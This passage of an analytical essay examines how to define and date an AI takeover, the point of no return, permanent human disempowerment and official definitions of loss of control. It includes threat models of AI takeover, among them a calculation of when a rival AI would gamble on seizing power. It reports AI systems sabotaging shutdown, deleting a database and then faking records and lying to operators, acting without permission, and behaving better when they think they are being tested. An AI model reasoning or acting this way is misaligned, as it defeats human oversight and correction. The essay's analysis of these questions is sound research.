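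The first state to reach a given level of AI capability would not necessarily be able to win any conflict. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, number these levels and suggest that a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* likewise rejects the idea that the United States would automatically become supreme if it built superintelligence a week before China.

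Nuclear weapons make the standard even harder to meet, because a country that has lost every battle can still destroy its enemy's cities. Patell and Guest say that a holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which they doubt will be possible. If a first strike destroyed 95% of an opponent's 300 warheads, 15 would remain. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising her interview with two sceptics, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, describes an attempt at dominance on those odds as a massive gamble. However, AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build, so that the leading country could quickly assemble the means for a disabling strike. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of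 an AI Race*, report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence designed them.

This dispute applies only partly to AI takeover. Fear of losing cities deters governments, but an AI with unusual goals might not care about cities, although it would presumably care about its data centres and power supply. The literature on states can also be wrong about who holds the advantage. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might use superintelligence to put itself at the top of a world hierarchy, and that the AI might then escape control and take that place.

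Rivals have a reason to act before anyone gains a decisive strategic advantage, because afterwards it would be too late. Patell and Guest define "trampling" as using such an advantage to threaten another country's survival. They argue that fear of trampling could lead a government to attack first even if the advantage is technically impossible. Rivals would find it hard to believe the leading state's promises of restraint, because a penalty that would deter it today might seem trivial once it was overwhelmingly powerful, and its leaders or their intentions might change. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival's bid for sole dominance through AI.

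The likelihood of a preventive war is much less clear. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range of opinion and Zachary Burdette and his colleagues at the low end. Burdette's research for the think tank RAND, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, finds that war is most likely when leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the first mover's lead to last. Such expectations can therefore lead to war even if they are wrong. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) say that expectations of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage drive an all-out race, and they recommend making the United States more resilient instead of racing.

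AI systems could face the same pressure. Sotala imagines two AIs that could each gain a decisive strategic advantage if they prepared for long enough. Suppose one of them has a 20% chance of taking over today. In two years its chance would be 90% if the other had not moved first, but it thinks there is an 85% chance that the other will. Waiting would therefore give it only a 13.5% chance of success, so it would attempt a takeover now, long before it could expect to win.

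### An advantage never used, and a victory without one

An AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage long before it governed, just as the Spaniards may have been unbeatable in Peru decades before they destroyed the last Inca state. Bostrom's standard is harder to meet than the historians' test in one way, since the Spaniards only had to defeat the forces available in Peru and could not have defeated France and the Ottoman Empire as well. But it is also easier to meet because someone who has never attacked anybody can have a decisive strategic advantage, while the historians' test applies to an invader who is already in the country and trying to rule it.

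The United States may once have been in that position. In the discussion of Grace's guide, one commenter argued that the United States could have dominated the world just after 1945 by bombing Soviet cities while it alone had atomic weapons. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. But even people who think the United States could have done it do not say it took over the world in 1945. It left other governments in place and lost its atomic monopoly within a few years.

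By the same reasoning, an AI that could defeat everyone but stays idle has not taken over, as long as people go on making decisions without regard to it. This becomes doubtful once they know what it can do. If ministers dropped policies because they feared the AI's reaction, it would be shaping the course of civilisation without using force. On Bales's account of unused power, it might have dominated people from the start. But people who are dominated in this sense can still make every decision themselves, and after a takeover they no longer do. Gaining the ability to win any conflict is better described as the point at which human rule starts to depend on the AI's restraint.

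An AI could also take over without first having a decisive strategic advantage. It might gamble on a 20% chance of success and win, or find allies at the right moment, as Cortés did. Once it ruled the world, it would presumably have a decisive advantage, since nobody could resist it. But because that advantage would come from the takeover itself, a forecaster watching for an unbeatable AI would get no warning.

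Sotala's "gradual takeover" scenario fits the definition even less well. Companies, governments and individuals hand more and more tasks to many different AI systems, until the systems make all the decisions and people depend on them too heavily to stop. He classes this as a major rather than decisive strategic advantage. No single system could defeat all the others, and it would be hard to count them as a single holder of a decisive advantage unless they acted together. If takeover required a decisive strategic advantage, it would never happen in this scenario, even though humans would no longer decide anything important.

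## When does it become too late to prevent a takeover, and could anyone tell?

At some stage in Sotala's gradual takeover, people lose the ability to stop it. Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that losing the last chance to prevent a takeover matters more than anything that follows. In his view, the date of AI takeover is the point of no return, the day when people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly. He thought this could come years before the milestones forecasters usually watch for, such as the deployment of superhuman AI or a doubling of the world economy within four years.

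His reason is that people who plan their work around a forecast need to know the last date on which acting would help. He quotes Ord on existential risk in general. Ord noted that the effects of climate change are very delayed, so humanity could pass a point of no return well before the worst of them arrived. Ord therefore advised people to focus on "the time of action" rather than the time of the event.

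Ord kept those two times apart, whereas Kokotajlo calls the earlier one, when it becomes too late to prevent a takeover, the "takeover" itself. This is a good way to get planners' attention, since the earlier time may matter most to them, but it stretches the word because AI may not yet have taken control.

### Three futures in which no AI rules

Kokotajlo gives three examples. In one, somebody has built an AI agent with superhuman general abilities and keeps it cut off from the outside world. Nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon build and release their own versions, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. Once those versions are released, only another unaligned AI will be strong enough to oppose them. Kokotajlo thinks it is already too late to prevent a takeover in this situation, even if the conquest takes years.

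Nobody has lost any power yet in this example. The developer can still delete its system, and governments could still send police into its rivals' data centres, but people don't have enough time. If the rivals need eight months to catch up, and a treaty or a solution to the alignment problem would take two years, work to prevent the takeover had to start sixteen months before the first system existed. The point of no return can therefore come before anyone has built the AI that eventually takes over. It can also come before any AI has a decisive strategic advantage, since a confined system can't defeat anybody.

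In another example, many weak or narrow AI systems spread through the economy and growth begins to speed up. Their abilities improve much faster than the methods for making them safe. The systems are so profitable that political opposition prevents people from slowing development or keeping AI out of positions of power. People who worry about the risk wish they had built a political movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker. Human institutions are still making all the decisions, including the ones that lead to the takeover.

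However, political opposition can fade, so it is a weak sign that the last chance has gone. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that by September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a wave of incidents involving misaligned models. A number of researchers and industry leaders had also come to believe that the danger justified slowing AI development soon. The two companies' voluntary restraint may not last, but anyone who had decided a few years earlier that commercial pressure ruled out any slowdown would have been wrong.

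In Kokotajlo's remaining example, no AI system seeks or holds power, and the systems are good at persuasion but not much else. People have used them to make public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. Alternatively, the community trying to reduce the risk has broken up or become worse at working out what is true.

None of these futures contains a takeover if takeovers are dated by an AI's military strength or by who governs. These futures are relevant only because Kokotajlo expects a takeover to follow. If none ever followed, it would be odd to say that one had happened on the day people lost the ability to prevent it.

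He later added that other disasters, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, could also take this ability away by ending all useful work on AI risk. He wanted forecasts of AI progress to cover only the points of no return that AI causes, and decisions such as whether to go to graduate school to take account of all of them. If a student sees a 20% chance that AI will make her work useless by 2035 and a further 5% chance that some other disaster will do so first, she should plan around 25% but report 20% as her AI forecast.

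### Too late for whom, and by what means?

Kokotajlo's definition of the point of no return refers to "we AI risk reducers", a fairly small group who could lose their influence while others kept theirs. In the example of the boxed AI, researchers may have no hope of persuading rival developers, but a head of government might still be able to shut those developers down. The group could also reach its point of no return by breaking up after a quarrel, even if other people could take up the work the following week. The point of no return for humanity as a whole would depend on whether anyone could still act, so it would usually come later.

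The date also depends on how far the risk must fall to count as "significantly" reduced. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 40%, and the best available plan would cut it by 15 percentage points if people began in 2030, by 5 points if they began in 2034 and by 1 point if they began in 2038. If a cut must be at least 10 points to be significant, it becomes too late between 2030 and 2034, but if 3 points is enough, it becomes too late between 2034 and 2038.

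One commenter on the post objected that the idea makes sense only relative to a set of possible interventions. He gave the example of a falling ball, which gains about 10 metres per second of speed each second. When it becomes too late to stop the ball hitting the ground depends on the net. A net that can hold the ball at 20 metres per second will work for the first two seconds, and one that can hold it at 40 will work for the first four. He expected influence over the real world to be so complicated that nobody could identify a single useful date. He thought a pessimist should conclude that most of the loss has already happened, some of it when OpenAI was founded and some in 1960, when Norbert Wiener failed to drop everything and work on the problem. Another commenter suggested 1837, the time of Charles Babbage's early work on computing, in case AI turns out to be impossible to align.

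At the other extreme, if every physically possible action counts as an intervention, it is never too late. A third commenter pointed out that somebody could always happen to type the code for a safe superintelligence.

Kokotajlo replied that he agreed with nearly all of this but had not made the mistake, since his definition already named a group and he had allowed in the post that influence might be lost gradually over years. He measured the loss against the influence people have now, so the point of no return comes when most of that influence is gone, which can't already have happened. The critic still objected that the post treated gradual loss as an afterthought and that its title set "the date" beside "the day" as if they were the same kind of thing.

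The critic is right that no such date exists until someone chooses the people and the means. The definition can still be useful, since many deadlines depend on details like these. The last day to leave for a wedding, for example, depends on whether the guest has a car. But Kokotajlo's reply makes the loss relative to present influence, so a campaigner in 2026 and another in 2036 will be looking for different dates, and a historian in 2060 would have to pick a year to measure from before using the definition.

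Influence might also grow over time. One commenter observed that people today are trying to shape outcomes they cannot see, and that they will know more later and be able to do more. A group could then lose the ability to reduce the risk and regain it after a scientific discovery or a change of government, which would mean it had not passed a point of no return. Nobody can rule out such a recovery at the time the ability is lost.

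Losing all influence also doesn't make a takeover certain. If the risk is 60% and nobody can change it, there is still a 40% chance that things turn out well by luck, perhaps because the released systems prove less dangerous than people feared. The definition even covers cases where a takeover is unlikely. Suppose alignment turns out to be easy and only a 2% risk remains, from causes nobody can affect. People have then lost the ability to reduce the risk significantly, so this fairly safe world is past the point of no return by the letter of the definition. Kokotajlo clearly did not mean that, so his definition needs to add that the remaining risk is high.

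### Watching for warning signs

Even if the people, the means and the size of the effect were all settled, someone would still have to notice when it became too late to prevent a takeover. In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes a warning system for loss of control, a related danger. The system adapts a method that intelligence agencies used in the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. The method separates indicators (behaviours to watch for) from indications (documented cases of those behaviours).

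They propose seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, drift away from safe behaviour over time, and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal that only looked right during training. They also cite indications from experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Another comes from a 2025 incident in which an AI coding assistant deleted a live database after repeated instructions to change nothing, created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the damage, and falsely told its operators that they could not restore the data.

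The proposed scale has six levels.

| Level | What observers would see, in outline |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across different uses, or two or more indicators in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
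| 5 | Failed controls, useless corrective measures and harm on a large scale |

The database incident is hard to place on this scale. It was isolated and brief, which suggests level 2. But the assistant did real damage and tried to conceal it, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues link this pattern of behaviour to deception, self-preservation and scheming. The incident fits the outline of level 4 except that level 4 involves widespread incidents. Two careful readers could disagree by two levels about an event that is already over and well documented. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on which level the world has reached.

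Their scheme includes a threshold beyond which people cannot restore systems to a safe state "without destructive measures". This resembles a point of no return but is easier to reach, because people past it might still be able to prevent a takeover by destroying the data centres. They also acknowledge that dangerous systems may already be in use at scale by level 4, that AI systems act faster than people can respond, and that control might be lost in a way nobody has thought of. They expect some organisations to lose meaningful control before recognising the signs.

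A larger problem with using the seven indicators to date the point of no return is that they all describe the behaviour of AI systems, while Kokotajlo's examples depend mostly on people: how soon rival developers catch up, how strong the political opposition is, and whether the public can still reason about the danger. An AI that stayed contained and did nothing unusual would trigger none of the indicators, even as the time left to prevent a takeover ran out. And if persuasion tools had ruined public reasoning, the judgement of the people reading the warnings would have suffered too.

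### What reviewers could tell in 2026

AI companies and outside reviewers have tried to measure part of the danger directly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. It also lists ways this conclusion could be wrong. Relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and models might recognise tests more often than the company believes.

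A model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research which found that awareness of being evaluated reduced models' covert behaviour and that unawareness increased it. For this reason, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had already questioned in March whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, in a review of an earlier report by the company.

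METR's researchers returned to the subject in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public version. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

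A reassuring test result is weak evidence of safety if the test could easily miss the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. A test reports "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low, but also 70% of the time when it is high. After a report of "low", the chance that the risk is high is 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.855), or about 7.6%, only slightly below the original 10%. If the test missed a high risk only 5% of the time, the same report would reduce the chance to about 0.6%. Jurkovic and colleagues questioned which of these two kinds of test Anthropic has. Any reassurance based on an AI's limited abilities also stops being valid as those abilities grow.

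Reviewers with more access have also found it hard to tell when a threshold was crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, considers the danger from AI that automates AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold by then. Anthropic had defined this threshold in advance and was watching for it, yet nearly four months later expert reviewers could still say only that the crossing was plausible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public has less evidence than METR or Anthropic, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative to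 avoid helping other developers.

Cotra writes that the science is immature, with no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even for the next few months. Any estimate of the point of no return has to look further ahead, because it depends on whether measures started now will work in time.

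A warning also helps only if somebody acts on it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a dispute between the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin complained that the company's revised safety policy had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility may well lead to better decisions, but if people have to argue about the response after a warning arrives, the warning must come early enough to leave time for the argument.

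### The last chance in hindsight

The historians' test closest to the point of no return is the failure of the last realistic attempt to expel an invader, such as Manco Inca's siege of Cuzco. Both mark the loss of a realistic chance to stop the conqueror, so both require a judgement about what was realistic, and both can come decades before the conqueror's rule is complete.

Historians can at least point to a failed attempt. The chance to prevent an AI takeover could disappear without anyone trying to use it, as it does in all three of Kokotajlo's examples, leaving no failed attempt for historians to date. Expelling an invader is also a different task from preventing an invasion. For the Incas, the equivalent of Kokotajlo's date would be the last day they could have kept the Spaniards from gaining a foothold, which came before the siege. People who had missed the last chance to prevent an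 AI takeover might likewise still have some chance of reversing it.

People trying to prevent a takeover will waste their effort if they wrongly believe they still have time, but if they wrongly believe it is too late, they may give up and so cause the failure they expected. The second mistake is usually worse when the stakes are this high. They can plan without knowing exactly when it becomes too late. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the point of no return has already passed can value a project at about 70% of what it would be worth if there were certainly still time. For most projects worth doing, that reduction would not change the decision.

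## When is humanity permanently disempowered?

Humanity is permanently disempowered if it has lost power and will never regain it. People may still hold power for years after missing the last chance to prevent an AI takeover, and they may win it back after losing it. If AI systems ruled the world for thirty years and people then overthrew them, humanity would have been disempowered, but not permanently.

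### Three kinds of lost power

Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment: domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Domination is illegitimate power over people, where power over someone means being able to get them to do what they otherwise would not. Such power can be legitimate. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the players train and where they play, with their consent and for their good. The coach has power over the team but does not disempower it. AI overseers would dominate people if they sent them to work in mines for the overseers' own ends and punished anyone who refused.

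Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build good lives, with food, shelter, friends and some sense of purpose. AI systems would incapacitate people without giving anyone an order if they bought so much farmland, water and electricity that most families could no longer afford to eat.

Disenfranchisement, the loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, can leave daily life almost unchanged. People might live long, comfortable lives while AI systems alone decided which technologies to develop and whether to settle other planets.

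Domination may be too broad a criterion for the endpoint of humanity as a whole. Suppose an AI system hires people at good wages to further its own goals. Bales thinks this is domination because the system is not using its power for the workers' benefit, even though they do benefit and the benefits might outweigh the harm. His view seems to cover many human employers too. If so, much of humanity is already dominated in this sense, but few people would say that human power has ended.

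Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as humanity's loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction. This is close to disenfranchisement, and people could remain alive and prosperous after it happened. Extinction would normally bring the same loss, but Bales notes an odd exception in which AI systems carry out a plan that people left behind after the last human has died. In a sense, humanity would still be directing civilisation.

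### Can AI gain power without taking it from people?

Bales argues that humans would not necessarily lose power if AI systems gained it. The simple argument for disempowerment says that AI systems will gain power and that one party's gain is always another's loss, but it uses "power" in two senses. A gain in power over others is always someone else's loss, because nobody can dominate without dominating someone. But one party can gain the power to do things without another losing it, as his example of the researcher who cures cancer shows. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that it helps with almost any goal. That is a reason to seek the power to do things, so it does not imply that humans will lose power.

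People often make this point by saying that power is not "zero-sum". Bales avoids the term because using it would require measuring one party's gains and another's losses on a common scale.

AI systems could still disempower people, but the argument needs another step. They might seek power over people to use human labour or to stop people interfering. Bales thinks this is likely only within a middle range of ability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone, because less capable systems could not control people, while more capable ones would gain little from human workers and face little threat from human opponents.

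He acknowledges that this zone may not exist, because any system strong enough to control people might be so strong that it has no need to. A system might also pass through the zone, dominating people while they were useful or dangerous and then leaving them alone. Humanity would then be disempowered, but only temporarily.

Even inside the zone, an AI system would have reason to use force only if it worked better than trade. Countries often find it cheaper to buy from their neighbours than to invade them. An AI system that attacked people would give them a reason to shut it down, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. It might instead gain power over people through trade and persuasion, but then someone would have to explain how ordinary economic dealings would disempower them.

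AI systems could also disempower people by taking resources that people need, whether or not those people were useful or dangerous. How much the systems took would depend on their goals. Bales compares a trading system that gives advice on a single trade within the next minute with one that tries to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. The first needs few resources, but the second can always use more. If systems with unlimited goals could seize nearly everything, they might leave people too little to live on. Many systems with modest goals might together have the same effect.

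Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require AI systems that are far more capable than people and pursue goals without a natural limit. He thinks the case for disempowerment is relatively strong if those assumptions hold, but in 2024 he judged the arguments for them speculative. AI systems have become much more capable since then, which makes the assumption about capability easier to accept but does not settle whether they will pursue goals without a natural limit.

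Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, focuses on those goals in reply to arguments by Carlsmith, Leonard Dung and others. As Thorstad presents it, Dung (2024) argues that people will build misaligned AI systems and that, because power is useful for a wide range of goals, these systems will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad objects that the usefulness of power does not show that systems would pursue it that far. He gives the example that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

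A small misalignment would not be enough either. In Thorstad's example, a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned but hardly threatens human rule. To disempower humanity, a system would have to care far too little about the harm of doing so, or want something else so much that it outweighed that harm.

Thorstad's evidence that capable systems will avoid such extremes is weaker. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and it refused for sensible reasons. This shows that the model could recognise the right answer, but not what a system would do if it had the power to act. Thorstad also says that a system aiming to disempower humanity would not reveal its plans. His objection concerns how much power each agent would seek, whereas Carlsmith allows for disempowerment through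 the combined power-seeking of many systems. Still, Thorstad is right that evidence of AI systems seeking some power is not evidence that they would seek enough to disempower humanity permanently.

### What "nearly all of humanity" means

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith describes the endpoint as unintended power-seeking that scales "to the point of permanently disempowering ~all of humanity", where the "~" means "roughly". One AI system could do this alone, or many could do it between them.

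Great damage alone does not meet Carlsmith's definition. In an earlier step of his argument, AI systems cause more than $1 trillion of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, but he stresses that this is very different from disempowering humanity. Sharing power does not meet the definition either. Suppose a misaligned system had made so many copies of itself that people could not destroy them all without shutting down the internet, and they agreed to let it keep some of its power. People would have lost only part of their own power. Carlsmith doubts this arrangement would be stable, because a system with long-term goals would still have reasons and opportunities to take more.

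He treats existential catastrophe as a separate step, with its own probability, because how bad it is to lose power depends on what the AI systems do with it. If they were conscious and happy, or shared some human values, the future might still be good. He rejects one argument for expecting a good future, that sufficiently intelligent systems will recognise what is right and pursue it. A program built to lose at chess will not start trying to win because it is made more intelligent. He thinks unintended disempowerment is very likely to be catastrophic.

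Carlsmith thinks sharing power with AI systems may eventually be the right thing to do, but he wants people to choose it knowingly. He does not claim that humans have a deep right to rule over AI.

His definition is harder to apply when a group of humans uses AI to seize power. If 500 people used an obedient AI army to rule everyone else, the phrase "~all of humanity" would seem to fit those who had lost power. But Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that seek power in unintended ways, and he says his estimate leaves out cases in which AI empowers the wrong people. In Bales's terms, the 500 would dominate everyone else and might incapacitate them, but humanity would not be disenfranchised, because some humans would still shape civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki's definition does not settle the case, because it leaves open how influence has to be distributed among people.

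This case is best described as the 500 disempowering nearly everyone else, rather than AI disempowering humanity. That would change if the army stopped obeying the 500, though the change might make little difference to most people, who already had no say. Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is quite different from a democracy losing it, so the value of what humanity would lose depends partly on who held power beforehand.

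### Low influence and a low chance of recovery

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish permanent disempowerment from two other endpoints, human extinction and an irreversible collapse of civilisation. They define disempowerment as permanent when no realistic means of restoring human influence remains.

A legal right to take power back may not give people a realistic way to do so. A ministry might be entitled to switch off its AI systems but have no staff left who know how to do the work those systems do. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask whether people could reverse the handover in practice.

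They use separate quantities for the influence people have and their chance of avoiding permanent loss. In simplified notation, H(t) is the influence people have at time t, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. Q is the probability that people will keep or regain meaningful influence, given some hazardous process F, such as handing government over to AI:

Q = P(no permanent loss of influence | F)

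The probability of permanent loss is then 1 − Q. H describes the situation at a given time, while Q is a forecast of everything that follows. Either can be low while the other is high, as these invented figures show.

| Situation | Influence now (H) | Chance of avoiding permanent loss (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| An unbeatable AI system sits idle while people govern | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| AI systems have seized every government but rely on power stations that people run | 0.1 | 0.8 |
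| AI systems have seized every government and need nothing from people | 0.1 | 0.05 |

People in the idle system's world have far more influence than people whose governments AI systems have seized but who still run the power stations. However, they are more likely to lose that influence permanently. H has no agreed scale, so 0.9 and 0.1 mean only "a lot" and "a little".

In the same notation, if people lose their influence in year s, the loss is permanent only if H(t) stays close to zero for every later year t. An observer in year T has seen only the years from s to T, so calling the loss permanent always requires a forecast of the years after T.

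A long period without recovery is weaker evidence of permanent disempowerment than it seems. Suppose observers think they are equally likely to be in either of two worlds. In the first, people have a 1% chance of regaining power every year, forever. They will almost certainly succeed eventually, but there is a 37% chance that they won't have done so after a century. In the second, their chance is 10% in the first decade and halves each following decade, which leaves an 81% chance that they will never succeed. After a century without recovery, the observers should be only about 69% confident that the loss is permanent.

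Better evidence would show why people could not recover. For example, observers might find that AI systems controlled all the weapons and food, or that nobody still knew how to run a power grid. A surrender would not be enough to show that disempowerment was permanent. In the invented case from the start, the last people with any realistic hope of reversing AI rule give up in 2058, but recovery might have become impossible in 2052, or people not yet born might manage it in 2090.

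Permanent disempowerment can also happen without a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore calculate the chance of reaching any of their three endpoints by adding the cases that involve a worldwide catastrophe to those that don't. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, and a 30% chance that such a catastrophe would lead to at least one of the endpoints. The risk through catastrophe is then 3%. If there is also a 4% chance that people permanently lose their influence without a catastrophe, perhaps through gradual disempowerment, the total risk is 7%. A forecaster who considered only catastrophes would miss more than half of that risk.

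The chances of avoiding the three endpoints can't be multiplied either, because the endpoints may overlap. Suppose that after a catastrophe people have a 90% chance of avoiding extinction, an 80% chance of avoiding irreversible collapse and a 60% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment. Multiplying gives a 43% chance of avoiding all three. But if extinction and irreversible collapse happen only in futures where people are also permanently disempowered, the chance of avoiding all three is 60%.

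### After the last independent state

Of the historians' tests, the end of a conquered people's last independent state is the closest to permanent disempowerment. Both depend on who makes the major decisions, and not directly on how well people live. When Vilcabamba fell in 1572, the Incas lost the last state in which they made those decisions themselves, regardless of how life in the villages changed.

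A people can lose their sovereignty and still run their local affairs. Many communities in Mexico kept governing themselves long after the Spaniards took Tenochtitlan. Their members had lost any say over the empire but could still shape much of their own lives, which in Bales's terms is close to disenfranchisement without full incapacitation.

The comparison fails in a future Bales describes, where humanity keeps most of Earth's resources while AI systems take over the rest of the galaxy. The systems might leave Earth alone because they cared a little about people, or because people could retaliate with weapons that survived an attack. Every country on Earth might still be independent, so a historian applying the test would find no conquest. Yet people would have no say over nearly all of civilisation, and Bales counts them as largely disenfranchised.

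He leaves somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment, since people could still build a flourishing civilisation on Earth. Someone who cares mainly about people on Earth might reasonably say that they had kept their independence, while someone who cares about what becomes of the galaxy would say that humanity had lost almost everything.

A state can also survive after the people who run it have lost power. Bengal still had nawabs after the East India Company took control, and human governments could similarly keep their flags, parliaments and seats at the United Nations while AI systems made every important decision. The last independent state would then have lost its independence in practice, but there might be no treaty or captured city to show when that happened.

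The historians' test also does not establish permanence. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up what remained of Poland in 1795, and an independent Polish state did not return until 1918. A historian writing in 1895 could correctly have said that Poland's last independent state had ended a century earlier, but she would have been wrong to add that the Poles had lost their independence permanently.

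## When has humanity lost the ability to correct course?

While Poland had no independent state, Poles could still act together. They rose against Russian rule in 1830 and 1863, and although both risings failed, they kept some means of recovering power. With AI, by contrast, ministers might still run every government even though nobody could change what AI systems were doing.

To correct course, humanity has to notice a mistake, agree on a remedy and carry it out. It loses this ability once any of these steps becomes impossible. Official documents call part of this idea "loss of control", but they differ on how bad the situation must be before the term applies.

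### What the official definitions require

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains two definitions, both describing general-purpose AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. The definition in the main text adds that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The glossary instead requires "no clear path to regaining control", the wording used in the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities that AI scientists from many countries first agreed in 2025, used the same phrase, and Casper and Mindermann (2026) keep it in the July 2026 edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

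These phrases can lead to different answers. Suppose AI systems have seized the world's power grids, and engineers can get them back only by closing every large data centre for a year, which would cause a worldwide depression. The path is clear but extremely costly, so people have lost control by the main text's definition and arguably not by the glossary's. Suppose instead that nobody knows how to get the grids back for two years. Then a student finds a flaw that lets engineers do it in an afternoon. People had no clear path during those two years, although anyone who knew how could have regained control at little cost.

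The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, sets a lower bar for loss of control because its wording does not require control to be hard to regain. It applies the term to the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the Code at greater length, including a list of possible sources of these risks, such as misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking.

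Read literally, the Code covers things that have already happened. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. A user asked OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option, and it bought something without permission. Stix and colleagues doubt the drafters meant to include such cases. The Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

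California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. The loss of control must cause death or bodily injury, but the law does not define "loss of control" or require it to be permanent. If such a model ran a warehouse robot that stopped responding to its operators for ten minutes and broke someone's arm, the incident could qualify.

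| Where the definition appears | What it requires about regaining control | Least serious case it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 safety report, main text | Extremely costly or impossible | Control is very hard to regain |
| 2026 safety report, glossary; Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 | No clear path | Nobody can see how to regain control |
| EU Code of Practice | Nothing | Control is absent for a time |
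| California's SB 53 | Nothing, but someone must die or suffer injury | Control is absent for a time |

None of these definitions requires the loss of control to be irreversible. In the invented case from the start, the AI system ignores a shutdown order in 2047. The EU Code's wording applies from that day. The definition in the main text of the 2026 safety report applies only if other ways of stopping the system, such as cutting off its electricity, would also fail or cost a great deal. Neither definition requires AI to govern anything, which the system doesn't do until 2051.

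*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the main text's definition and builds a framework for emergency response on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". This difference matters most here because people can still correct course when regaining control is extremely costly, but once it is impossible, they are stuck with the result indefinitely. That result could be extinction, but it could also be a bad society that people survive in, or one in which they no longer matter.

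The definitions also differ on how people lose control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, and sets aside "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop deciding things themselves. Casper and Mindermann include both. If people drifted into dependence on AI without any system ever disobeying an order, that could therefore count as a loss of control in Singapore's document while falling outside the scenarios the safety report examines.

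### Apollo's taxonomy

A policy adviser interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) complained that loss of control remains poorly defined and covers a very wide range of events, technically including a chatbot getting around a safety rule. Earlier writers mostly treated loss of control as a threshold, with a system either under human control or not. *Signals in the Noise* treats it as a matter of degree, varying in severity and duration.

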